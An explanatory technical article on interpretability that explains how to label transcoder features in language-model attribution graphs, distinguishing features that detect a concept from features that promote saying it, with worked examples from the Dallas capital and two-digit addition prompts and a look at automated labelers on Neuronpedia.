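# Telling features that detect a concept from features that promote saying it when labeling attribution graphs

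## What a node in an attribution graph is and why it has two sides

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model predicted one next word for one prompt. Most of its points, called nodes, stand for small units inside the model that were active while it processed the prompt. Its arrows show how strongly each unit raised or lowered the activity of other units, and how strongly it affected the final prediction. Anthropic published the current form of the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

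The nodes in a new attribution graph are identified only by index numbers, so someone has to examine each unit, decide what it does and write a label such as "Texas" or "say Austin". Any conclusion a reader draws from the graph depends on those labels. But "what it does" covers both what makes the unit fire and how its firing affects the rest of the model, and a short label usually describes only one of these.

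### From tokens to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or special characters) and predicts the next token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put into words:

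residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is this running sum. It starts as the token's own vector, and later layers can use the output of earlier layers only by reading the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A fixed function then turns the logits into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, the logits that matter are those at the last token, "is".

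An MLP consists of neurons, and one could draw a graph with neurons as nodes. Most interpretability researchers have avoided this, because a typical neuron fires on several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. They train a second, much wider network to imitate the MLP, under pressure to keep only a few of its units active at a time, and hope that each unit will then stand for something a person can name. These units are features. (The word also covers neurons where a graph uses them directly: a feature is any unit that is active on some inputs and writes a fixed direction when active.)

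### What a transcoder feature reads and writes

The imitating network is a transcoder. It receives what the MLP receives and tries to reproduce what the MLP puts out. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give its two equations in matrix form; for a single feature *i* at a single token position, the first one comes to

aᵢ = f(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the MLP's input, eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and bᵢ is a constant. The dot product eᵢ · x is large when x points in the direction of eᵢ. The function f cuts off low values. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which returns zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The result aᵢ is the feature's activation, and the feature fires when aᵢ is above zero.

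The second equation rebuilds the MLP's output from the features that fired:

ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Each dᵢ is a decoder vector. Whenever feature *i* fires, it contributes in the same direction, dᵢ, and its activation determines only how much. Nearly all the terms are zero on any given token. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

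A feature's encoder vector eᵢ determines what it responds to, and its decoder vector dᵢ determines what it does when it fires. Replacing dᵢ would not change which texts the feature fires on, while replacing eᵢ would change the texts but the feature would still write dᵢ. Of the two usual kinds of evidence about a feature, activating contexts (the text excerpts on which it fires) are evidence about the encoder, and logit effects (the tokens whose scores it directly raises or lowers) are evidence about the decoder.

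Training does not force a feature's encoder vector eᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ to represent the same concept. Ameisen and colleagues minimize the squared distance between the reconstruction ŷ and the true MLP output, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector. Neither term compares the directions of eᵢ and dᵢ. The older sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so a feature that reads "Texas" mostly has to write "Texas" back. A transcoder instead imitates the MLP's computation, which often turns one concept into another.

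On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has active features that Ameisen and colleagues write as _6 + _9. They fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and their decoder vectors raise the scores of outputs ending in 5. A single feature cannot detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two numbers. Before the cutoff, its activation is a sum of one contribution from each number, so the total for 1+4 and 2+3 must equal the total for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature fires on both of the first pair, it must also fire on at least one of the second, though neither of those sums ends in 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features that detect a particular pair of endings and promote the ending of the sum. The Anthropic team at first mistook one of these for a detector of sums ending in 5 when going only by stored text excerpts.

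A node's two sides can also involve the same concept. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Each feature reads "Copenhagen" from the residual stream and writes more of it for the next feature to read.

Chains like that are one reason Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads at one layer, through one encoder vector, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction at a layer is then the sum of what all features at that layer and below write to it. The Copenhagen chain collapses into features at layer 1, and the average path from input to output in that graph shrinks from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the cross-layer version loses some faithfulness. The per-layer graph for the same prompt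 shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and if the real model does this too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it. A smaller problem for labeling is that the layer number on a cross-layer feature gives only the layer where it reads, while it may write to layers as late as the final one.

### Building and pruning the graph

A transcoder only approximates the MLPs it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add the transcoder's errors back as constant terms. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions each position draws on) and the scaling factors of the normalization steps at the values the real model computed. The patched network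 exactly reproduces the real model's output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another in this network is linear.

The graph of this network has four types of node. A feature node is one active feature at one token position, so a feature that fires on two tokens has two nodes. An input node is the embedding of one prompt token, the vector that starts the residual stream at that position. An error node is the transcoder's reconstruction error at one layer and position. It has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it. A logit node is a candidate next token.

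The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two. To get that weight, one follows every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads, and adds up the results. With per-layer transcoders and no attention in between, it is just the dot product of dₛ and eₜ. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. All the contributions entering a feature node together make up its activation before the cutoff, apart from any constant term. For a logit node, the direction that raises that token's score takes the place of the encoder vector.

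The arrows into a feature node therefore involve its encoder, and the arrows out of it involve its decoder. A label based only on the contexts that activate the node fits its incoming arrows but may not fit its outgoing ones.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix A, they compute

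B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

which adds up the strength of all paths of every length between each pair of nodes. They rank nodes by their total influence on the logits and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of it. A similar pass over the edges keeps about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The team calls its thresholds arbitrary, and they matter a good deal: for one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 0.95 leaves 236 nodes, 0.8 leaves 55 and 0.7 leaves 27. The choice of transcoder matters too. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used per-layer transcoders on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, and their graphs still held around 585 features at a threshold of 0.7.

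Many of the surviving nodes do nearly the same thing. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different capitalizations and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group such nodes into a supernode and treat it as one unit. They group by similar activating contexts, logit effects or edges, depending on the claim they want to make, and they acknowledge that the process is somewhat subjective. It is also slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours.

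Some grouping is hard to avoid, because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. The Anthropic team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and searched for a feature active on all twelve, but found none.

All of this describes the patched network, so any conclusion about the real model is a hypothesis that needs separate tests. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

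### Detection features and "say X" features

Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of feature easiest to label. Input features activate on specific tokens or groups of closely related tokens, and are common in early layers. Output features promote specific tokens, or groups of closely related tokens, as the next output, and are common in late layers. They label output features "say X", where X is the promoted token. The acronym graph has a "say DAG" supernode, preceded by "say DA_" and "say _A", where an underscore marks a letter that can vary.

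"Detection feature" is a somewhat broader term than "input feature". It covers any feature whose role is to recognize a token or concept in the text so far, including concepts that no single token expresses. Many of these features are in the middle layers, where labeling takes more work. To label features there, the Anthropic team looked at contexts, logit effects and neighboring nodes together.

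One prompt from the methods paper shows both kinds built around the same word: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Its graph has features for the token "Sally", and these have direct edges to "say Sally" features. If both groups carried the bare label "Sally", the step from having read the name to being about to produce it would vanish from the diagram. (The graph leaves out something else here. It does not explain why attention went back to the earlier "Sally", because the method takes attention patterns as given.)

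Every feature has an encoder, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder, which determines what it writes, so one feature can both detect a concept and promote saying it. The labels "detection feature" and "say X" indicate which role matters more for the prediction at hand. The _6 + _9 features, for example, detect a pair of digits and also directly promote outputs ending in 5. Arora and colleagues describe a similar case among the raw neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An automatic labeler used the texts that activate neuron 8079 in layer 23 to describe it as responding to "is" in phrases about state capitals. In the graph for the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues put this neuron in a group called "say a capital". Changing only its activation flipped the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions. The labeler's description is accurate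 about when the neuron fires but omits its effect on the output.

A node's layer is only a rough guide to its role, and so is a direct edge to the answer. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features that recognize Michael Jordan are name detectors, but they have a direct edge to the "basketball" logit because attention heads carry the features' output from the name to the last position.

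### The Dallas graph, and who makes graphs like it

In the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the main supernodes are "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The first four are named for things the model has read or inferred, and the last two for things it is about to say.

This prompt has become a standard test case because groups outside Anthropic can now make such graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed an open library for this as part of Anthropic's fellowship program, mentored by two researchers who co-wrote the original papers. The library, circuit-tracer, handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. Users can run it from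 a Python notebook or the command line. They can also use it without installing anything on the website Neuronpedia, which shows the contexts that activate each node beside the tokens the node most promotes and suppresses. Neuronpedia also accepts uploaded graphs made with other methods. Version 0.2.0 of the library added support for cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia listed open ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B alongside that release. In 2026 the site added graphs from a group called OpenMOSS that also trace attention.

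Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organization Transluce, build their graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. This removes the error nodes that come from a transcoder's imperfect imitation of the MLP. On the Dallas question, their method kept 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with a different kind of unit. A follow-up from the same team, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and extends the work to Qwen3 32B.

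Graphs that use neurons as nodes have the same labeling problem. A neuron reads through its incoming weights and writes through a fixed output vector, so it has the same two sides as a transcoder feature. The two kinds of unit may also be less distinct than they look. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which examined circuit-tracer graphs for nine open transcoders, argues that many transcoder features are really single neurons.

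## Reading both sides of a node and choosing its label

A person labeling an attribution graph by hand clicks on a node and reads its card. The card shows text excerpts on which the feature fires, the tokens whose logits it most raises and lowers, and the node's strongest incoming and outgoing edges on the current prompt. The labeler reads the excerpts, then the token list, then the outgoing edges, and chooses a label.

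A card that Ameisen and colleagues published for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" is an easy case because everything on it fits one label. The node belongs to the "say DA_" group, and its excerpts are full of acronyms such as ERDA, JPDA and ISDA. The tokens it promotes most are "ada", "da", "adas" and "oda", with "dag" in tenth place. Its strongest incoming edges come from features for "Digital" (0.098) and "Analytics" (0.083). Its strongest outgoing edge (0.118) goes to a later feature that promotes "D_" and mostly "DA_", and its direct edge to the "dag" logit is 0.042. On many other nodes, the excerpts and the token list suggest different labels, or the token list suggests none.

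### Activating contexts

The excerpts on a card range from the strongest activations found in a large body of text down to nearly zero, and shading shows how strongly the feature fires on each token. For each excerpt, the labeler writes down the trigger token (where the feature fires most strongly) and the token right after it. The labeler then checks which of the two stays the same across excerpts.

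If the trigger stays the same and the next token varies, the feature is probably a detector. Ameisen and colleagues label one feature "digital" because it fires strongly on "digital" and similar words such as "digitize" but not on other words. Triggers don't have to share a spelling. Another of their features fires on tokens that end in the digit 6, and also on "six" and "June".

If a feature fires on different tokens but the same token keeps following them, it may be a "say X" feature. The feature labeled "say dag", for example, fires on several different tokens, and "dag" comes next every time. Ameisen and colleagues also checked that "dag" was the token whose score the feature raised most.

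That second check is necessary because the token after a trigger is only correlated with the feature. If a feature fires on "Los", "Angeles" will follow in most of its excerpts whatever the feature's decoder vector writes, because English text often mentions Los Angeles. When the trigger and the next token both stay the same, more excerpts can't settle whether the feature helps the model predict "Angeles". The Anthropic team made this kind of mistake early on with a _6 + _9 feature, because numbers ending in 5 kept following the trigger.

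The strongest excerpts can also be about something other than the prompt. One feature in the Michael Jordan graph fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A labeler who read only the top excerpts would label it "synergy", but Ameisen and colleagues put it in the Michael Jordan group because it fires on his name, which is what matters on this prompt. It helps to read excerpts where the feature fires about as strongly as it does on the prompt. On the "say DA_" card, the weaker excerpts shift from acronyms containing DA to others such as CCGA, and then to names like "Rangda". A node that fires only faintly on the prompt may be doing something closer to what these weaker excerpts show.

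A feature can also seem to respond only to a few inputs because those inputs are so common in the stored text. The Anthropic team found it hard to tell such features from ones that are truly that specific.

Finally, the labeler should look at which token the node fires on in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. In one poem, Claude 3.5 Haiku used this feature for planning, and it was active before the model had written the word. "Planning to end on green" would be an accurate label here, whereas "green", copied from the excerpts, would suggest that the poem already contained the word.

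### Logit effect

The model's output matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Call the vector for token v uᵥ, and the average of all these vectors ū. For a feature *i* with a single decoder vector dᵢ, the logit effect on v is

logit effect of *i* on v = dᵢ · (uᵥ − ū)

Subtracting the average shifts every token's number by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the final probabilities. But it makes the sign meaningful, because a positive number means the feature raises this token's score more than the average token's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same centered vectors for the logit nodes of its graphs.

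All the decoder vectors of a cross-layer feature end up in the residual stream, so the labeler has to add them before multiplying. If the feature reads at layer s and the model has L layers, then

logit effect of *i* on v = (dᵢ,ₛ + dᵢ,ₛ₊₁ + … + dᵢ,ʟ) · (uᵥ − ū)

This example uses invented numbers. The vocabulary has four tokens, and each vector has two entries instead of the thousands in a real model. The feature reads at the second-to-last layer. It writes (0.5, 1) at that layer and (1.5, −1.5) at the last layer. The average output vector is (1, 1).

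| Token | Output vector | Minus average | Effect of first write | Effect of second write | Logit effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Texas | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Dallas | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The two writes add up to (2, −0.5). The score for "Austin" is 2 × 2 + (−0.5) × 0 = 4, the highest of the four, so the output side of the label is "say Austin". Someone who looked only at the first write would have chosen "say Texas". Someone who left out the average would also be misled, because the raw product for "Texas" is 2 × 1 + (−0.5) × 3 = 0.5, and the feature would seem to promote "Texas" slightly.

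To get from this list to the effect on a prompt, multiply by the feature's activation. With an activation of 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the score of "Austin" and takes 0.5 from "Texas". The gap between them grows by 2.5, which multiplies the odds of "Austin" over "Texas" by e²·⁵, or about 12. (In a real model, a normalization step rescales the residual stream just before the output matrix, by an amount that differs between prompts. The list is therefore better for ranking tokens than for predicting how far a score will move.)

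This multiplication produces a ranked list for any feature, so it is easy to read too much into the list for a feature in an early layer. Such a feature mostly acts on later features, but its decoder vector will still lie closer to some tokens' output vectors than to others, perhaps by accident. Ameisen and colleagues say that the list is typically more meaningful for features in later layers. Their "Analytics" features, for example, contribute to "dag" mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond of their 18-layer model, and less through the direct path that the logit list measures.

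In many models the residual stream also grows roughly exponentially in size from layer to layer, so an early layer's output becomes a small share of the total unless it is written again later. A cross-layer feature can write its own output again at later layers. Some of Anthropic's cross-layer features write strongly all the way to the last layer, some write mainly to one or a few layers, and most fall in between.

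The position of the node matters as much as its layer. The residual stream at each position yields the prediction for the next token. For a node on "Dallas" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the logit list shows the feature's direct effect on the prediction of the token after "Dallas". The model predicts "Austin" after "is", and a node on "Dallas" can affect that prediction only through attention, so its logit list can be clear and still be unrelated to "Austin".

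The lists are also hard to read because many entries are word fragments. To see that one feature promotes a range of sports, a labeler has to recognize "lac" as the start of "lacrosse". The bottom of a list is often noise even when the top is not. For example, the tokens that the "say DA_" feature lowers most include "kr", "Burke" and "terne".

Despite these limits, the logit effect provides evidence that isn't available from excerpts. Automated labelers have also begun to use it. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) presents a labeling method for Neuronpedia that adds the top promoted tokens, partly to catch "say [next token]" features.

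### Outgoing edges on the prompt

A feature's logit list is the same on every prompt, but a node's outgoing edges are proportional to the feature's activation on the current prompt. The edges also include effects that attention carries to later positions, and they show which later features receive the node's output. On the "say DA_" card, the edge to the next "say D_" feature is almost three times as strong as the direct edge to "dag", so most of the node's influence on "dag" probably passes through other features.

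This evidence is most useful for middle-layer features, many of which are neither clear detectors nor clear "say X" features. But a node's neighbors need labels too, so it makes sense to start with the easy nodes at both ends of the graph and work inward. Patel and colleagues note that human tracers often search backward from the output.

A node's edges can reveal a role that its logit list doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the English graph, the features that fire on an opening quotation mark in English have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. One of them has its strongest negative edge to a feature that raises "large" in Romance languages and lowers it in other languages, especially English. So the quotation-mark feature helps the model say "large" in English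 by suppressing a feature that would have made the word less likely. "Opening quote in English" is a good label, but it needs the addition "suppresses non-English 'large'" to explain why the node matters.

An attribution graph can miss negative edges because it contains only features that are active on the prompt. If one feature suppresses another completely, the suppressed feature has no node, so the graph has no edge showing the suppression. For example, in questions about well-known people, features for known entities turn off "can't answer" features, but a graph for Michael Jordan doesn't show this. To find such cases, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one of the two.

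Edges also omit any effect a feature has on attention patterns, because the method freezes them. A node with weak outgoing edges may therefore still have an effect. In the "opposite of small" graphs, the antonym features seem to act on the features for "large" largely by changing attention. The word "National" in the acronym prompt may be another case, since its features have little measured influence on "DAG" and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention.

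One might hope to avoid depending on a single prompt by using the fixed weights between features. For two features connected through the residual stream, the fixed weight is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors, over the layers in between, with the target's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a "say a game name" feature. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, almost any two of them have some weight between them, including pairs that never fire together and so never affect each other. The team then multiplied each weight V from a source *i* to a target *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

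adjusted weight = V × average(aᵢ · aⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations and the averages run over a large text sample. Most of the unrelated connections dropped out, while an "ultimate frisbee" feature and another "say a game name" feature remained. This is a useful second opinion on a label. It is not a clean one, because the correction can also lift a tiny weight to the top of the list if two features often fire together, and it handles suppression poorly.

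### Choosing the label

No published procedure covers every kind of label, but the practice of Anthropic's authors and of Patel and colleagues adds up to a workable rule:

| Label | Activating contexts | Logit effect | Outgoing edges on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: "X" | Triggers share a token or concept | No clear pattern, or X itself | Mainly to features that make use of X |
| "say X" | Triggers vary; X often follows | Clearly raises X | To the X logit or other "say X" features |
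| Two-part: "on X, says Y" | Triggers share X | Clearly raises a different Y | To Y, or partly to each side |
| "suppress X" | Any | Clearly lowers X | Strong negative edges to X or "say X" |
| Context: "in an acronym" | Only the kind of passage is constant | No clear pattern | To several features that fit the passage |

A large enough set of excerpts can support a detection label, which is a claim about text. Excerpts aren't enough for a "say X" label, however regularly X follows the trigger, because that label is a claim about the model's output. It needs evidence from the logit list or the edges.

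A feature is hard to label when it detects and promotes the same thing. If its excerpts are about Texas and "Texas" heads its logit list, both "Texas" and "say Texas" fit, and only its outgoing edges can distinguish them. The node is acting as a concept if those edges run to features that use the state to find something else, such as its capital, and as an output feature if they run to the "Texas" logit.

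A node should be labeled "suppress X" only if the tokens whose logits it lowers most are consistently related to X. A few unrelated fragments at the bottom of the logit list aren't enough. When a node does suppress X, the label should include that, because lowering the logit for "Texas" and raising it are opposite effects. Patel and colleagues therefore keep "suppress X" groups separate from groups for X and for "say X".

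Context labels are for features whose triggers share a situation but no token or concept. The acronym graph has features for being in an acronym and for an N at the start of an acronym. Both have positive edges to "DAG", although neither specifies which letters to write. Such labels are vaguer than "say DAG", but a more specific one would be a guess.

Some features will fit none of the rows. A LessWrong post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, proposes sorting features into input, output, cross and obscure ones before labeling them, which gives unclear features their own category. Its author says the scheme is untested. Even without it, a labeler can record one half of the label and leave the other open, as in "on state names, output unclear". A partial label is still useful. Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels on middle-layer features let them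 see significant structure in their graphs.

### Applying the rule to the Dallas prompt

Patel and colleagues published descriptions of six features from one Gemma-2-2B graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They checked the descriptions by hand after a language model wrote them from text excerpts and the tokens each feature promotes. The transcoders work one layer at a time, so each feature has a single decoder vector and the simpler logit formula applies. The last column below gives each feature's suggested label under the rule.

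| Label from Patel and colleagues | Fires on | Raises or lowers | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (state) | "Texas", Texas cities and counties | Raises "Texas", "TX", "Texan" | Texas |
| say capital city | Prepositions and articles before places | Raises "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra", "berra" | say a capital |
| say "governor" | State names, "State", state officials | Raises "governor"; lowers federal and national terms | on a state, says governor |
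| capital (economics) | "capital" in texts on finance | Not reported | the word "capital" |
| City / city-list | City names; commas and "and" in lists | Raises "Seattle", "Chicago", "London", "cities" | on cities or lists, says a city |
| Dallas (city) | "Dallas" and local names | Not reported | Dallas |

The Texas feature is the hard case just described, with the same concept on both sides. On this prompt, "Texas" is the wrong answer. If the feature is active on the final "is", its direct effect is to raise a competitor of "Austin", and it can help the model only through later features that turn the state into its capital. This is plausible because Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the step from Dallas to Texas comes first, and Texas and "capital" together then lead to "Austin". "Texas" is therefore the better label, since "say Texas" would make it hard to see why the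 node helps. The table has no edges, though, so this is an inference from a different model's graph.

The excerpts alone would mislead someone labeling the "say capital city" node. Its triggers are words such as "in", "from", "under", "the" and "to", which suggest a label like "prepositions". A reader looking for the reasoning behind "Austin" would then skip the node as grammar. However, a place name, often a capital, tends to come after these triggers. That is only a correlation, but the logit list supports it, since it includes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". (The entry "berra" is the second half of "Canberra".) The excerpts and the logit list therefore both support a "say X" label, and the triggers are so varied that the label loses little by omitting them.

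The "say governor" feature, by contrast, fires on one recognizable concept, US states and their officials, and promotes a different one. The published label records only what it promotes, and the researchers checked only that side, confirming that the top promoted tokens are all forms of "governor" or "govern". In a graph about a state capital, "say governor" alone looks out of place. The label "on a state, says governor" explains why the feature is active, since the prompt mentions a state and implies Texas. The table doesn't show whether the node contributes to "Austin". It might pass on the information that the text concerns a state, or it might just raise the score of a wrong answer. Its outgoing edges would be the place to look.

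The label "capital (economics)" accurately describes the excerpts, in which the trigger is nearly always the word "capital" in passages on loans, markets and production. But the prompt is about a city, and the feature presumably fires because the same word appears. A reader may wrongly conclude from the label that the model was representing the financial sense. The evidence so far supports only the label "the word 'capital'", perhaps with a note that the excerpts are mostly financial. If the node's edges lead to "say a capital", the node supports the correct sense despite its excerpts, but if they lead to features about money, the economic label was right and the node represents the wrong sense of the word for this prompt.

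The remaining two rows are easier. "Dallas (city)" is a plain detector that fires mostly on "Dallas" and more weakly on Texas and its counties. The city feature fires on many city names and on the commas and conjunctions between them, and the researchers describe it as polysemantic, meaning it responds to more than one thing. Since it also promotes city names, a two-part label fits it better than "city", which would make it look like another detector of "Dallas".

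### Addition features

In two-digit addition, a labeler can see every input on which a feature might fire, which is impossible in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation on the equals sign. An operand plot shows these activations as shading on a square, with a on one axis and b on the other. For this set of prompts, the plot completely describes when the feature fires. To show the feature's effect on the output, the team also plotted how much it raises or lowers each number token, in some cases from 0 to 999.

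The operand plots distinguish features that detect two digits from features that detect their sum. A feature that fires when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 produces a regular grid of 100 points, ten apart in each direction, while a feature that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 produces 1,000 points along 20 diagonal lines. The _6 + _9 feature has the grid pattern, and it directly promotes outputs ending in 5.

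Neither half of the label is enough on its own. "Numbers ending in 6 and 9" omits the arithmetic, which makes it look as if a later feature still has to work out the last digit. "Say a number ending in 5" suggests that the feature would also fire on 7 + 8 or 1 + 4, but Claude has other features for those. In the fixed weights, the team found several kinds of these pair features, including ones for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, feeding into the features that promote a final 5. If they all had the output label, the graph would show a row of identically labeled nodes feeding one another. A two-part label such as "_6 + _9, says _5" distinguishes them and still shows what they share.

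The graph for 36+59 has the same pattern on a second path, which handles rough size instead of the last digit. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The middle node again has operand features as inputs and a result feature as its output. The two paths then combine to give 95.

Some output plots would be hard to guess from any set of operands. One feature promotes what the team calls simple numbers (small ones, multiples of 100 and a few standouts such as 360). Another promotes numbers that start with 95 and, more weakly, numbers that end with 95.

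Outside the addition prompts, the excerpts for the _6 + _9 feature would have given a labeler little evidence of what it detects. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 to 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number to predict was 45. It was also active in academic citations, including one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature fires just before the model has to predict that year. These passages have no subject in common and often don't contain a visible 9. The one obvious regularity is that a number ending in 5 comes next, which is how the feature first got the wrong label. The operand plot showed that the feature also depends on the inputs, one ending in 6 and the other in 9.

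Even with both plots, the labeler has to check the node's edges in the prompt's graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and its graph includes "4 + 5" features. By default, these features push the model to say "9", which would be wrong here. When the text signals that more steps follow, as the multiplication does, they also trigger later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two effects as having opposite signs. "4 + 5, says 9" would be a fair general label for these features, but "4 + 5, passes on 9 to be multiplied" better describes their role in this graph.

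## Labels written by a language model from stored examples

Hovering over a node in a Neuronpedia graph shows a short label that a language model wrote in advance, without access to the graph. These labels take almost no effort compared with reading cards by hand, so they are often the first thing a reader learns about a node. But a labeler (here, a language model and its prompt) has only the evidence that its designers put in the prompt. Whether it can distinguish "Texas" from "say Texas" depends on that evidence and on the instructions for interpreting it.

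### Why older labelers miss "say X" features

Until mid-2025, Neuronpedia's main labeler was oai_token-act-pair, which follows a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that the labeler receives the five excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, as lists of tokens with each token's activation beside it. It must then complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find", so whatever it writes will be a detection label. Another common labeler receives 20 excerpts with the activating tokens marked and has to describe what they have in common, so its labels also describe the text.

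Some labeling prompts go further and tell the labeler to ignore the words after the one that activates the neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) explains neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Its prompt includes a reminder that a neuron's activation can depend only on earlier words, so the description "cannot depend on words that come after". This is correct for when a neuron fires, because the model hasn't processed the next word yet. But if a feature promotes "dag", the tokens after its triggers are the best hint of this in the excerpts.

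The language model usually gives a "say X" feature a vague label. The feature may fire on brackets, commas and digits that have nothing in common except the token that follows. A labeler that looks for what these triggers share will name the kind of document they came from.

### Neuronpedia's method of June 2025

Lin gives this as one reason for a new labeler, *np_max-act-logits*. Neuronpedia describes it as an attempt to replicate the labeler that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. The language model receives the trigger tokens and the 24 tokens around each one. It also receives two lists that the older method left out: the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most, and the tokens that come immediately after the triggers. If the tokens after the triggers show a pattern, the model should answer "say" followed by the pattern. Labels must also be short. For one feature, the new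 label is "sounds", where the older method used 23 words.

Lin ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, the last ten of the model's 26 layers, and made its labels the default in attribution graphs. This range is sensible because logit lists are more informative in late layers. Nodes from earlier layers may have labels based on less evidence. For example, Neuronpedia's label for feature 1979 in layer 8, "without", comes from *np_max-act*, a simpler version that shows the language model the triggers and texts but no logits.

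The first two rows below are Lin's own examples, and the other two are features from the same set of transcoders.

| Layer and feature | Older label | New label | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 5943 | A mix of places, politics and code | cities | Nairobi, London, Dublin, Sydney |
| 20, 14110 | Bracketed citation numbers | say number 8 | Efq, RenderAtEndOf, itſelf, myſelf |
| 20, 13971 | Research citations, figures and tables | say "number 1" | 1, ১ (a Bengali 1), surla, ukone |
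| 20, 15676 | Relationships between people or things | say "one" | nhau, another, one, друг |

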